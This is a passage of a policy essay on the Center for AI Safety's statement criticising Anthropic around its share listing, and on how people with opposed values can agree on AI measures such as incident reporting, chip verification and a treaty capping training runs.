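On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. Six days later, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according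 to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

The signatories have sharply opposed values. They include Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism; Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on superintelligence; and Émile Torres, who coined the term TESCREAL with Gebru. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that they "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

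Accelerationists, who want less regulation, and the organisers, who want more, can both agree with the statement's condemnation of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". An accelerationist can read this as a complaint that Anthropic wants rules that would burden smaller competitors. The organisers, Constantin reports, accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

Anthropic's defenders can point to actions that involve some sacrifice. It endorsed SB 53, delayed a major training run and restricts access to its most capable models. Two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, joined more than 1,000 AI workers in supporting an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. The company also warned investors in its prospectus that its views on safety could bring "political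 backlash", Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. That warning is only weak evidence of sacrifice, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

Part of the disagreement comes from judging AI companies by different standards: how safe they are compared with their rivals, and how much risk they create overall. A company can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe, just as the most careful driver in a street race is still a danger to pedestrians. The comparison with rivals matters to a customer choosing a model or a researcher choosing an employer. People who never agreed to the race to build AI have more reason to care about the overall risk, which a company's good intentions do not reduce.

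### Agreeing for different reasons

People can often agree on a policy even when they cannot agree on principles. Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, and several AI measures are examples.

| Policy | Why people with different values might support it | Where they might part |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of serious incidents | It warns of catastrophe, makes companies answerable and helps customers to choose | Whether regulators may halt a system after a report |
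| Defences against pandemics and cyberattacks | They save present lives, protect future ones and make it safer to publish models | Whether better defences justify faster development |
| Technology for checking what AI chips are doing | It makes a pause possible and lets rival countries verify each other's promises | Whether to start a pause, and who may inspect |

Qing Yuan recommends that countries use a similar method, starting with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health to build trust for harder negotiations. The method's weakness is that the easier matters may have little to do with the main danger, since years of cooperation on flood warnings would not settle who may train a superintelligence.

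People could support a halt to superintelligence for different reasons. Scher and colleagues want one mainly because they fear AI systems that escape control, but they expect others to support it out of concern about unemployment, war or oppression. Their draft treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Existing models would stay in use.

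That last provision would please a teacher who uses an AI tutor but might disappoint a translator who has already lost work to current systems. The coalition would be harder to hold together if researchers solved the problem of controlling AI. Those who had joined because of that problem would want to lift the ban, while people who feared for their jobs or distrusted the companies would want to keep it. Negotiators can make a later dispute less likely by specifying in the treaty what evidence would end the ban and who would judge it, although some supporters might then refuse to sign.
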